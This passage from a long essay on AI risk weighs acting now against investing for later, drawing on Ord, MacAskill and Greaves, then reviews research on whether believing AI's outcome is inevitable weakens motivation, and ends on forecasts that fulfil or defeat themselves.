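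Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

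The two dates are closer than they look because they concern different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research long before it could outperform 90% of lawyers. Policymakers therefore need to know which of these systems would cause people to lose their influence, and a date for "AGI" doesn't help much with that.

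Even individual forecasters often allow for a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but that he sees a 10% chance it will take more than 25 years.

Ord compares a minister who ignores the early dates to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts think there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't carry on as usual just because a quiet year is also plausible. By the time the date is certain, AI will probably already be transforming the world, and only crude responses will be possible. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is enough to make some work urgent even for someone who thinks a later date is more likely.

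### Acting now or investing for later

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) makes the case for waiting. MacAskill defines people's influence at a given time as how much expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. If people in the future will be more influential, altruists today can invest their money and pass it on to them. At a real return of 5% a year, the money would be worth about 17,000 times as much after 200 years. MacAskill also counts recruiting people who share one's aims as an investment, so waiting can include active work.

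MacAskill expects later people to be more influential mainly because they will know more. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how to protect the long-run future. MacAskill thinks such a person should have passed philanthropic money on to us. We may be making mistakes that will seem just as obvious in 2400.

He illustrates the value of better information with an example in which one person has a 60% chance of using some money well and a later person would have an 80% chance. Other things being equal, the first person should pass the money on. Suppose the wait is five years and, as Ord estimates, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the money useless. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, compared with 0.6 for acting now. If the money also grows by 5% a year, waiting is worth 0.82.

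So far, waiting is better. But Ord thinks that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. If a dollar achieves 50% more today because few others are spending on the problem, acting now is worth 0.9, and the donor should act now. Each of these numbers is a guess, and a modest change in one could reverse the conclusion.

MacAskill also thinks people should be suspicious of any argument that puts them at the most important time ever. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a random person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under reasonable assumptions, a randomized trial result that just reaches the usual standard of significance is only about three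 times as likely if the trial's hypothesis is true as if it is false. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticizes this argument and the one from growing knowledge, and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

The enormous number of future people matters less for deciding what to do about AI. A donor choosing between giving now and giving in 2040 doesn't need to know whether 2026 is more influential than the year 900,000. MacAskill accepts that only times she can pass resources to should affect her decision, but he still thinks it unlikely, before looking at specific evidence, that today is the best time to give in the next thousand years. That would be a good reply if she could influence that whole period, but she may not be able to influence most of it if advanced AI could lock in the future by 2050.

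MacAskill thinks the best argument on the other side is that technology is now advancing unusually fast. If the economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so such growth can't last. Decisive inventions are more likely to arrive during rapid progress like today's. MacAskill replies that this period could last for several centuries, and any of those centuries might be the decisive one. That reply was stronger in 2020, before AI systems could do a day's work without help, but it still has force for someone who shares the longer timelines of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

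### Which work should come first

Whether to act now or wait depends on the work, because some work loses its value if done too early and some if done too late. Ord made this point in 2014 in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He compared our view of the future to nearsightedness, because we can't make out the shape of distant things. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that developers have switched to another kind, or that somebody would have solved the problem anyway.

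Ord listed several kinds of work that should still come early. One is working out which problem matters most, because a group heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues. Another is training, since a skill learned at 25 is useful for longer than one learned at 50. Recruitment can be even more valuable. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could lead to a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

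He was less sure about what he called serial depth, which matters when each stage of a job has to wait for the one before. An AI treaty might need two years to develop reliable monitoring tools, two to negotiate rules that rely on them and one to train inspectors. Hiring five times as many people would not reduce this to one year, because inspectors can't train with tools that don't exist. If the treaty has to work by 2032, the engineers need to start by 2027.

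In 2014, Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He suggested that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much then as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. Researchers now have powerful systems to study, and his median date is about 12 years away, so the case for postponing specific research is much weaker, except for detailed work on designs that nobody has built.

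Some slow projects remain worthwhile even though AI might arrive before they produce results. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that the book comes too late, it still has 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option, ignoring this risk, takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once the risk is included.

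For superintelligent AI, the work to do early therefore includes testing current systems, developing ways to verify agreements and training people who can move between problems. For malicious use, it includes screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, which take years to organize. Developers can't fix a fault specific to one model until they find it, so that work can wait, though they should act quickly once they do.

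### Whether anyone can tell what helps

Acting early is no use if people can't tell whether they are helping. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form of this worry from a complex one. In the simple form, if you stop to give a stranger directions, you change when he gets home, and that might lead to the birth of a tyrant several centuries later. But walking past him might also lead to one, and you have no reason to think either is more likely to. Greaves argues that such possibilities are no obstacle to choosing.

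The complex form arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent a disaster, but it might also make AI more useful and so speed up the race. US limits on chip exports could slow Chinese AI companies for a few years. But Ord warns that they may also push China to build its own chip industry, which could help it overtake the West by 2035. Whether the limits help may therefore depend on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows.

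This worry is serious for anyone who wants to improve the next million years, but less so for someone who wants to keep people alive for the next 30 years, who can often tell whether a measure makes a deadly virus harder to obtain. It also gives no special reason to delay, since the long-run effects of waiting are just as hard to predict. It is a reason to study which policies might backfire and to favor measures that people can undo.

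### Haste, racing and missed deadlines

In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to destroy the rival feudal lords without delay, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes this to show how easily people overrate the importance of their own time. The example also shows that a claim of urgency can serve someone who wants power. The king conquered his rivals and founded an empire, which collapsed about 15 years later.

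AI companies can use urgency in a similar way. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argue in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of imminent AGI is tilting many debates about AI's effects on society. They think the stories surrounding AGI make the industry's present course look inevitable and essential to continued US dominance. A government that believes this may weaken safety rules to save time.

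The five premises give a reason to reduce risk quickly, but they don't support such a race, because building superintelligent AI sooner would leave less time to reduce the risk. Urgent safety work can mean slowing down, as when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026. A company that wants to win the race for safety's sake also needs the premise that its victory would make a catastrophe less likely.

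Seizing power to prevent a catastrophe would be even harder to justify, because it could cause the lock-in that makes the work urgent. One useful test is whether other people could later reverse the step. A six-month halt that a parliament must vote to renew would pass this test, but giving one company permanent control over all advanced AI would not.

A deadline can also pass without anything happening. Ord expects that in 2027 this will hurt people concerned about AI risk, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its writers meant it as an illustration. He advises against summing up a forecast in a single year, since most listeners will think they can start complaining once that year has passed.

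Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and a skeptic gives 1%. If it doesn't arrive in that time, the odds favoring the forecaster over the skeptic should fall by only about a fifth, because the forecaster also thought it probably wouldn't arrive. If the forecaster had said 90%, the odds should fall by about nine-tenths. Someone who calls for urgent work because of a 20% chance can therefore be right even if transformative AI doesn't arrive within five years, but she needs to have given the 20% figure at the start.

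## Does believing in inevitability weaken motivation?

The case for urgent work gives people a reason to act, but people don't always act on their reasons. If believing that AI's outcome is inevitable makes them give up, the belief could do harm even if it is false. The most direct test would be to change how inevitable people think the outcome is and then measure how hard they work to improve it, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of predictions, political speeches, teenagers, climate messages and beliefs about free will.

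### Two theories that predict it

According to expectancy-value theory, people's motivation depends on how much they value a result and how far they expect their effort to bring it about. In the version that the psychologist Victor Vroom published in 1964, a person's motivation to do a task is roughly

E × (I₁V₁ + I₂V₂ + …)

E is how likely she thinks she is to do the task well if she tries. Each V is how much she values one possible result, and the matching I is how much she thinks doing the task well would contribute to that result.

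Suppose a student thinks she has an 80% chance of becoming a good safety researcher. On her own scale, she values preventing a catastrophe at 1,000 and interesting work at 5. She generously guesses that a good researcher could lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and she is sure the job would be interesting. Her motivation is 0.8 × (0.01 × 1,000 + 1 × 5), or 12. If she becomes convinced that the outcome is inevitable, the 0.01 falls to zero and her motivation falls to 4, all of it from the interesting work. The drop is the same whether she expects doom or abundance, because either way she thinks her work would change nothing.

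The theory doesn't predict that a high p(doom) alone will discourage her. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and still thinks she could lower it by one percentage point, her motivation stays at 12.

AI can also affect motivation more directly. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), students taking introductory programming described how access to AI affected their effort on assignments. Five of them seemed confident only while they could use it. Many who used AI enjoyed the work less because they no longer had to struggle for the answer. But they were reacting to a tool that could do their homework, and they might have felt the same whatever they believed about AI's long-run future.

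Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, describes how people respond to messages meant to frighten them into acting. They first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think so, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. A parent who reads that AI will probably kill her children, and sees nothing she can do about it, may stop reading about AI.

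The theories differ on the effect of fear. In expectancy-value theory, caring more about a catastrophe never lowers motivation. In Witte's model, a more frightening threat can make people who feel helpless more likely to avoid thinking about it. Both theories imply that a warning works better when it comes with something useful to do.

### When an AI has already predicted your choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A contained $1, and participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take it alone and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both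 boxes would always pay a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26% of a group who believed that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figure was 45% among people who only read about the AI and 42% among those who exchanged messages with it first, compared with 15.3% in the random groups. Across both experiments, the AI prediction, which no AI had actually made, multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds compare the number who gave it up with the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up.

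The people who left the extra dollar and took only Box B seem to have thought that their choice made the $3 more likely to be there, or at least was a good sign that it was. Someone who thinks that the contents are fixed and her choice is irrelevant should take both boxes, since she might as well have the extra dollar. Leaving the dollar therefore doesn't show that people stop trying to influence the future once they think a machine knows it. Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with what they chose.

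The study is more relevant to forecasts about people's own conduct. A safety researcher who hears that people like her always burn out within two years resembles the participants more than one who hears that doom is certain. If she treats the forecast as authoritative, she may start to plan around it. The effect doesn't seem to require the predictor to be a machine. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations, such as a job interview, 36.6% of choices followed the one-box pattern after a prediction by a human expert, 26.7% after one by an AI and 10.6% with no prediction.

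The influence can also outlast evidence that the predictor is bad. Some participants played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the share in the random groups of the earlier experiment. But at most $4 was at stake in a round and nobody had to do any work, so the experiments don't measure how long someone would persist with a difficult job.

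### Hopeful and gloomy speeches

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a speech in which an invented politician said that automation and AI would lead to a better future. In other versions, the politician said that they would lead to a worse future, with fewer jobs and lower wages, or that their impact was uncertain. A control group read no speech. Everyone could then support one of three petitions about AI policy.

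About 45% of the control group said they were willing to sign. The hopeful speech lowered this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced speech by 3.5, while the gloomy speech had no significant effect. The gloomy speech did raise the share who thought politicians should intervene, by 6.7 points, while the hopeful speech lowered it by 2.6.

The balanced speech reduced people's willingness to sign more than the gloomy one did, the opposite of what we'd expect if confident predictions of a bad future discouraged people. The effect of the hopeful speech fits the worry that optimism makes people complacent, but complacency doesn't explain why a speech about uncertainty had just as large an effect. Perhaps readers who saw good arguments on both sides no longer knew which petition to support.

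None of the speeches presented the future as beyond anyone's control. In every version, the politician promised policies to deal with AI, including protection for workers in the gloomy one. The study therefore tests hope and gloom about jobs, not inevitability or catastrophe. The effects were also fragile. When Battiston and colleagues analyzed the countries separately, the fall in willingness to sign was significant only in the United States, where it was about five points for both the hopeful and the balanced speech. Only about 3% of the whole sample later signed a petition online, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to particular speeches.

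*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Participants who read that AI would replace human labor were less willing to engage politically with its development than those who read that it would create jobs. The experiments compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one, so the difference could be because the first discouraged people, the second encouraged them, or both.

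Witte's model could reconcile the two studies. The gloomy politician offered a remedy, which may have kept readers from feeling helpless, while a message that only describes job losses might not do so. Neither team tested this explanation. Raff says in the University of Vienna press release *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that the psychological mechanism needs further research. Granulo suggests telling people that AI's course "is not predetermined", a sensible idea that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

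Warnings about extinction may motivate people less than warnings about more familiar dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. People may have felt helpless about extinction, but they may also have doubted the risk or cared more about immediate dangers. Some people may not take frightening forecasts seriously enough to be discouraged by them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study in which Menon and Zhang told people that AI could take jobs soon, and this did not make them worry much.

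### Feeling that AI is out of anyone's hands

The closest research on perceived inevitability is *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026), which draws on workshops held in 2024 and 2025 with German pupils aged 15 to 18. "AI resignation" is the paper's term for the feeling that AI is inevitable and overpowering, and that one has little power to shape the future. Pupils repeatedly said that they felt hopeless about the future and doubted that they could affect it. Many had set limits on their own screen time and then switched them off. One said he no longer got bored because he always reached for TikTok, and asked what else he was supposed to do.

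Siebold and colleagues attribute this mood partly to the public story that AI is inevitable and partly to how deeply apps and AI tools shape pupils' lives. The workshops can't separate these causes. A pupil who can't put down his phone has a reason to feel powerless even if he has never heard a forecast about AI. The workshops also covered data protection and popular stories about AI, which may have prompted some of the gloom. A resigned pupil might still join a protest, so a researcher would need to follow the pupils over time to find out whether resigned pupils do less.

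If resignation comes partly from how people picture AI, a better explanation might reduce it. The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested several messages. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people in focus groups and interviews who read that AI processes data but has no consciousness stopped describing it as a force taking over society and began to describe it as a technology that humans can control. The institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023 (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Learning how people design and run AI systems made participants less likely to think that AI can function without humans.

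A later guide, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026), says that distinguishing AI from human thinking "reduces fatalism and fear". Reducing both could be a problem for AI safety work, because people who no longer see a danger have less reason to work against it. Some participants felt less helpless because the message had reassured them that AI couldn't take over. That reassurance is also weak, since a system could escape human control, or help someone make a virus, without being conscious. A message meant to support safety work would describe the danger accurately and change only what people think they can do about it.

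People can doubt the government's ability to control AI and still want it to act. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, reports a December 2025 survey of UK adults in which 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, yet 85% wanted stronger laws to make it safe. A policy researcher in one of his focus groups said that giving up on rules because one has given up on government "would be surrender". But telling a pollster you want a law takes little effort. Stone also finds that supporters of regulation are more likely than opponents to be politically active, though this doesn't show that those who most distrust the government are the ones who act.

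### Climate doom and disbelief in free will

A much larger study, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, tested eleven short climate interventions with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One intervention presented facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and the gloomy message made them do less.

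Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so people may do it just to express alarm, but they have more reason to do tedious work if they think it will help. The pattern therefore fits the idea that fear without efficacy produces talk rather than effort. Participants may also have been tired or upset after reading the message, which would make them worse at a dull task whatever they believed. The message described climate change as terrible but not as unstoppable, so the study didn't isolate the effect of believing in inevitability.

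In a 2024 global poll by Ipsos and Futerra, a fifth of people under 35 said it was too late to fix climate change. We can't tell from the poll whether this belief makes them do less. The causation might also run the other way, with someone deciding it is too late because they don't want to give up flying.

An experiment planned for spring 2026 comes closer to testing the effects of believing in inevitability. Some participants would read that human psychology makes inaction on climate change unavoidable, others would read about successful climate campaigns, and a control group would read something unrelated. The researchers would measure fatalism, confidence in collective action, support for policies and intentions to act. The same design would work for AI, preferably with a real task added, because the tree-planting result shows that people's stated intentions can differ from the effort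 they make.

Research on free will suggests that a discouraging belief need not change behavior. Some early experiments suggested that people cheat more, or help others less, after reading that free will is an illusion. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 145 experiments, Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that reading such material weakened belief in free will by about 0.29 standard deviations. But after allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that it changed what people did.

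A small, temporary change in belief might have no visible effect even if a lifelong conviction would. Determinism also differs from fatalism, so someone can deny free will and still think effort works. The meta-analysis is therefore reassuring about disbelief in free will, but it provides less evidence about the effects of believing that nothing anyone does will affect how AI turns out.

### Coming to like what seems certain

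People who think an outcome is inevitable may also change their minds about whether it is good. In a study published in 2002, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election, varying what they read about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. People without a party preference didn't adjust their ratings to match the odds, perhaps because they had less disappointment to avoid.

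In expectancy-value theory, a person who comes to accept an outcome she thinks is inevitable loses motivation because she cares less about preventing it, in addition to any doubt that she could. An illustrator who dislikes AI-generated art but thinks it is unstoppable may begin to notice its advantages. If she later learns that a law could limit it, she may no longer want the law.

This matters most for people who expect abundance. They already think the outcome will be good, and they may become less critical of its details, such as who would own the machines. The hopeful speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made people less likely to want politicians to intervene, although the study can't show whether they also liked AI more because it seemed inevitable.

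The tendency probably has limits. Bush and Gore were both ordinary politicians, and it is much harder to see the good side of everyone's death. People could more easily come to accept a gradual loss of control to AI systems that came with high incomes and good medicine, because they could point to real benefits.

### Believers who keep working

Many people who thought the future was fixed have worked hard. Calvinists believed that God had decided before they were born whether to save them, and that nothing they did could change his decision. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that this doctrine made them work harder, because they were desperate to know whether God had chosen them and took disciplined work and worldly success as signs that he had.

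Historians dispute how much Weber's theory explains. The reasoning he describes resembles that of the participants who took only Box B. On this view, work can't cause salvation but can be evidence of it. Such reasoning motivates only people who don't yet know their fate, since a Calvinist certain of damnation would have had nothing to gain from looking for signs of salvation.

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels declared in 1848 that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat were equally inevitable, and in the same pamphlet they called on workers to unite. Marx later wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". He thought people could still affect when the revolution came and how much suffering came before it, so he had a reason to act.

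Other Marxists were more passive. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of Germany's Social Democrats before the First World War, called them a revolutionary party but not a party that makes revolutions. Critics on the left blamed the party's caution partly on its faith that socialism would come anyway. In 1940, the philosopher Walter Benjamin wrote that nothing had corrupted the German working class so much as the belief that it was moving with the current. The same doctrine thus accompanied feverish activity in some people and waiting in others.

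Today's accelerationists, such as supporters of e/acc and the founders of Mechanize, resemble Marx more than Kautsky because they work to speed up a change they think is coming anyway. A start-up's founders can also affect who profits from it.

Some safety researchers expect disaster and still work hard to prevent it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told *The Atlantic* in August 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. A month later he and Yudkowsky published their book calling for a halt. Soares evidently takes his forecast seriously enough to change how he saves, but it hasn't made him stop working. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in "Death with Dignity" that he had begun to work a little less hard as survival seemed less likely.

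Most of these cases are weaker counterexamples than they first appear, because the people in them thought something they cared about was still undecided. Soares, for example, thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe. A real counterexample would be someone who thinks nothing she or her allies can do will affect any part of the outcome, including when it happens and how much people suffer, and who works just as hard as she did before she came to believe this.

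### What could keep them going

Even a person like that could have reasons to continue. She might think she has a duty to try, even if her efforts cannot change the outcome. In Vroom's formula, doing her duty is a separate result with its own value, and she can be sure of achieving it. Or the work may have become part of her identity. If she has spent ten years in AI safety and all her friends work in it too, she would lose much more than a salary by leaving.

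Someone who welcomes an outcome she thinks is inevitable may see herself as helping to bring it about. A communist who thinks the revolution will come through people like him can find certainty encouraging because it means his side will win. This could explain accelerationists' energy, but it doesn't explain pessimists' energy well, because they don't want to help a catastrophe happen.

The pattern could also be a selection effect, in which the belief does discourage people but outsiders notice only those it didn't discourage. For example, if 1,000 safety researchers became convinced that doom is inevitable, 900 might leave for other jobs, and the 100 who stayed might be those who would have worked hard whatever they believed. A survey of people still in the field would then show the convinced researchers working as hard as everyone else. A careless reader would conclude that the belief is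 harmless, although it had driven 900 people out. Famous pessimists are an even more selective sample, because people who quit the field rarely become famous.

Researchers could test for selection by surveying students when they enter the field and following them for ten years, including those who leave. The survey would ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, how much difference they think they could make. If selection explains the pattern, students who think they can make no difference should leave more often, even if those who stay work hard. If students who think a catastrophe is more likely also leave more often, but only because they tend to think effort is useless, that would support expectancy-value theory.

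Evidence about what makes individuals stop would help test the other explanations, which make different predictions. People who work from duty should continue when nobody is watching, and after moving to a city where they have no colleagues in the field. People who work because of their identity should slow down after such a move, even if their beliefs stay the same. Those who see themselves as instruments should work harder as the outcome seems more certain, and lose interest if they learn that it would come just as soon without them.

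An experiment could separate the effect of expecting an AI catastrophe from the effect of feeling helpless to prevent it. Participants would read that a catastrophe is either very likely or fairly unlikely. Half of each group would also read that public pressure and safety research could change the odds, and the other half that neither could. Everyone could then spend as long as they liked on a dull task that raised money for safety research. The text would have to cover research as well as public pressure, because people who thought only pressure was useless might still do the task to fund research. Expectancy-value theory predicts that people who think neither would help will do less. Witte's model also predicts that those who feel helpless will do least when the catastrophe seems likely.

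Such an experiment would need roughly 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in participation from 45% to 42%, which is about the size of the effects in Battiston and colleagues' study. The texts would also have to be honest, because an experimenter who convinces thousands of people that nothing can be done about AI might discourage some of them permanently.

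## Forecasts that change the outcome, and hope as a reason to believe

People who hear a prediction about themselves may act differently because of it, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on the moon. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it helps bring about what it predicts, and self-defeating if it helps prevent it. If a forecast of AI catastrophe can do either, a forecaster has to consider how people will react to it as well as whether it is correct.

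### Bank runs and the year 2000

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the idea with an invented bank that is sound but, like any bank, can't repay all its depositors at once. A rumor spreads that it is about to fail, so many of them rush to withdraw their savings, and it does fail. Whoever started the rumor can then cite the failure as proof. Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each builds up its weapons in response to the other, and eventually they fight. AI developers who race because they expect their rivals to race are in a similar position.

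Real bank runs are weaker evidence than Merton's story suggests. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) reports that runs in the United States did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed were already different from those that survived. Schools provide better evidence. In some experiments, researchers picked pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. Under the most favorable conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the others. Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations are usually accurate, so the effect may be less common than its fame suggests.

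The standard example of a self-defeating forecast is the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900, and experts warned that computers would fail around the world. Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary.

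The economist John Quiggin disagrees, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, because countries that made much less effort also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999. The Senate committee called the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that other countries had made many late repairs, using what the early starters had learned. But it reported that the predicted failure rate for chips built into machines had fallen from 2–3% to 0.001% by late 1999. The forecast of disaster therefore seems to have been partly self-defeating and partly wrong.

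If an AI catastrophe never happens, people will probably have the same argument about safety work, with less evidence to settle it. They won't be able to compare our world with one where nobody did safety work, the way Quiggin compared Australia with Italy.

### When several forecasts are accurate

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would react to the forecast and make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied that an accurate public forecast is possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani made the same argument that year in *The Predictability of Social Events*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof.

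Let p be the probability a forecaster announces for an event, and R(p) the event's true probability once people have reacted to the announcement. The announcement is accurate if R(p) = p. Assume that R is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as p changes. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, R(p) is at or above p when p is 0, and at or below p when p is 1. R(p) must therefore equal p for at least one value of p, and a forecaster who announces that value will be accurate.

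The proof doesn't show that there is only one such figure. Suppose the true probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% if the announced figure is 30% or less. Above 30%, gloomier forecasts drive careful people out of the field and convince governments that cooperation is hopeless, so the true probability rises in a straight line to 90% at an announced figure of 70%, and stays at 90% for higher figures.

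| Announced | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Announcements of 10%, 50% and 90% are all accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though humanity would be much more likely to survive if she announced 10%. If she also cares about survival, she should announce 10%, which she can do without lying.

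The 50% forecast is accurate but unstable. If she announces 52% by mistake, the true figure becomes 54%. If she corrects her forecast to 54%, the true figure becomes 58%, and further corrections take it to 66%, 82% and finally 90%. If she starts from 48%, the same process ends at 10%. She could do great harm by honestly updating her forecast each time she found it too low.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A common scoring method penalizes a forecaster by the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast of p, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. If the event is a disaster, her score therefore gives her no reason to prefer a 10% chance of it to a 90% chance. She might even get a lower penalty from an inaccurate forecast that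 makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as we like if forecasts have limited influence. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

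If R can jump, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, a government might act only if the announced risk is above 20%, and the risk might be 5% if it acts and 40% if it doesn't. Any announcement above 20% is then too high, and any announcement of 20% or less is too low. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their announcements partly at random. Here, a forecaster could announce exactly 20% about 43% of the time and very slightly more the rest of the time. The average risk would then be about 20%, in line with the average forecast.

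But that solution requires many similar events to average over, and an existential catastrophe can happen only once. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can match the outcomes they produce and still be almost useless as predictions. For example, if a forecaster always said 50%, and this turned every event into a coin toss, the forecasts would match the outcomes perfectly.

### How much a p(doom) figure could matter

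A high public p(doom) could be self-defeating if it persuaded voters to support a treaty, but self-fulfilling if it drove researchers out of safety work or convinced investors that AI was about to become extremely powerful. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it. Yudkowsky was a critic, which may have influenced what Altman said, and Altman was describing the effect of years of writing rather than of a percentage. Still, ambitious people who hear that a technology could take over the world also learn how powerful it might be.

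However, more than one forecast can be accurate only if forecasts affect the outcome very strongly. Between any two accurate forecasts, the true probability must rise, on average, by one percentage point for every point added to the forecast. A rumor about a bank might have that much influence, because depositors can empty the bank in a day. It is hard to believe that raising a published p(doom) from 40% to 50% would make catastrophe ten points more likely.

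*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple model of weaker influence. If the probability would have been q without a forecast, then after an announcement of p it becomes

αp + (1 − α)q

where α measures the forecaster's influence. Suppose q is 10% and α is 2%. Announcing 90% would raise the true risk to 11.6%. An increase of 1.6 points in the risk of everyone dying would be terrible, but the forecast would still be badly wrong. The only accurate announcement is 10%, as it would be for any α below 1.

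Forecasts of p(doom) also contradict each other. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which studies prediction markets, argues that a public forecast is most likely to fulfill itself when no strong signal competes with it. Yampolskiy's 99% competes with LeCun's estimate of effectively zero, so neither can easily become the figure everyone plans around. An official forecast that most governments trusted might have more influence.

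A prediction about what people will do, such as that no government will sign a treaty, is more likely to be self-fulfilling than a p(doom) figure, because it affects the decisions it predicts. A p(doom) figure depends partly on technical facts that no forecast can change, such as how hard superintelligent AI is to control.

### The climber's leap

Private beliefs can also help make themselves true. In an 1895 address, published as *Is Life Worth Living?*, the philosopher and psychologist William James argued that faith in an uncertain result is often the only thing that makes it come true. He asked his audience to imagine a mountain climber whose only escape from a dangerous position is a terrible leap. Confidence that she can make it will steady her feet, but she will fall if she doubts herself.

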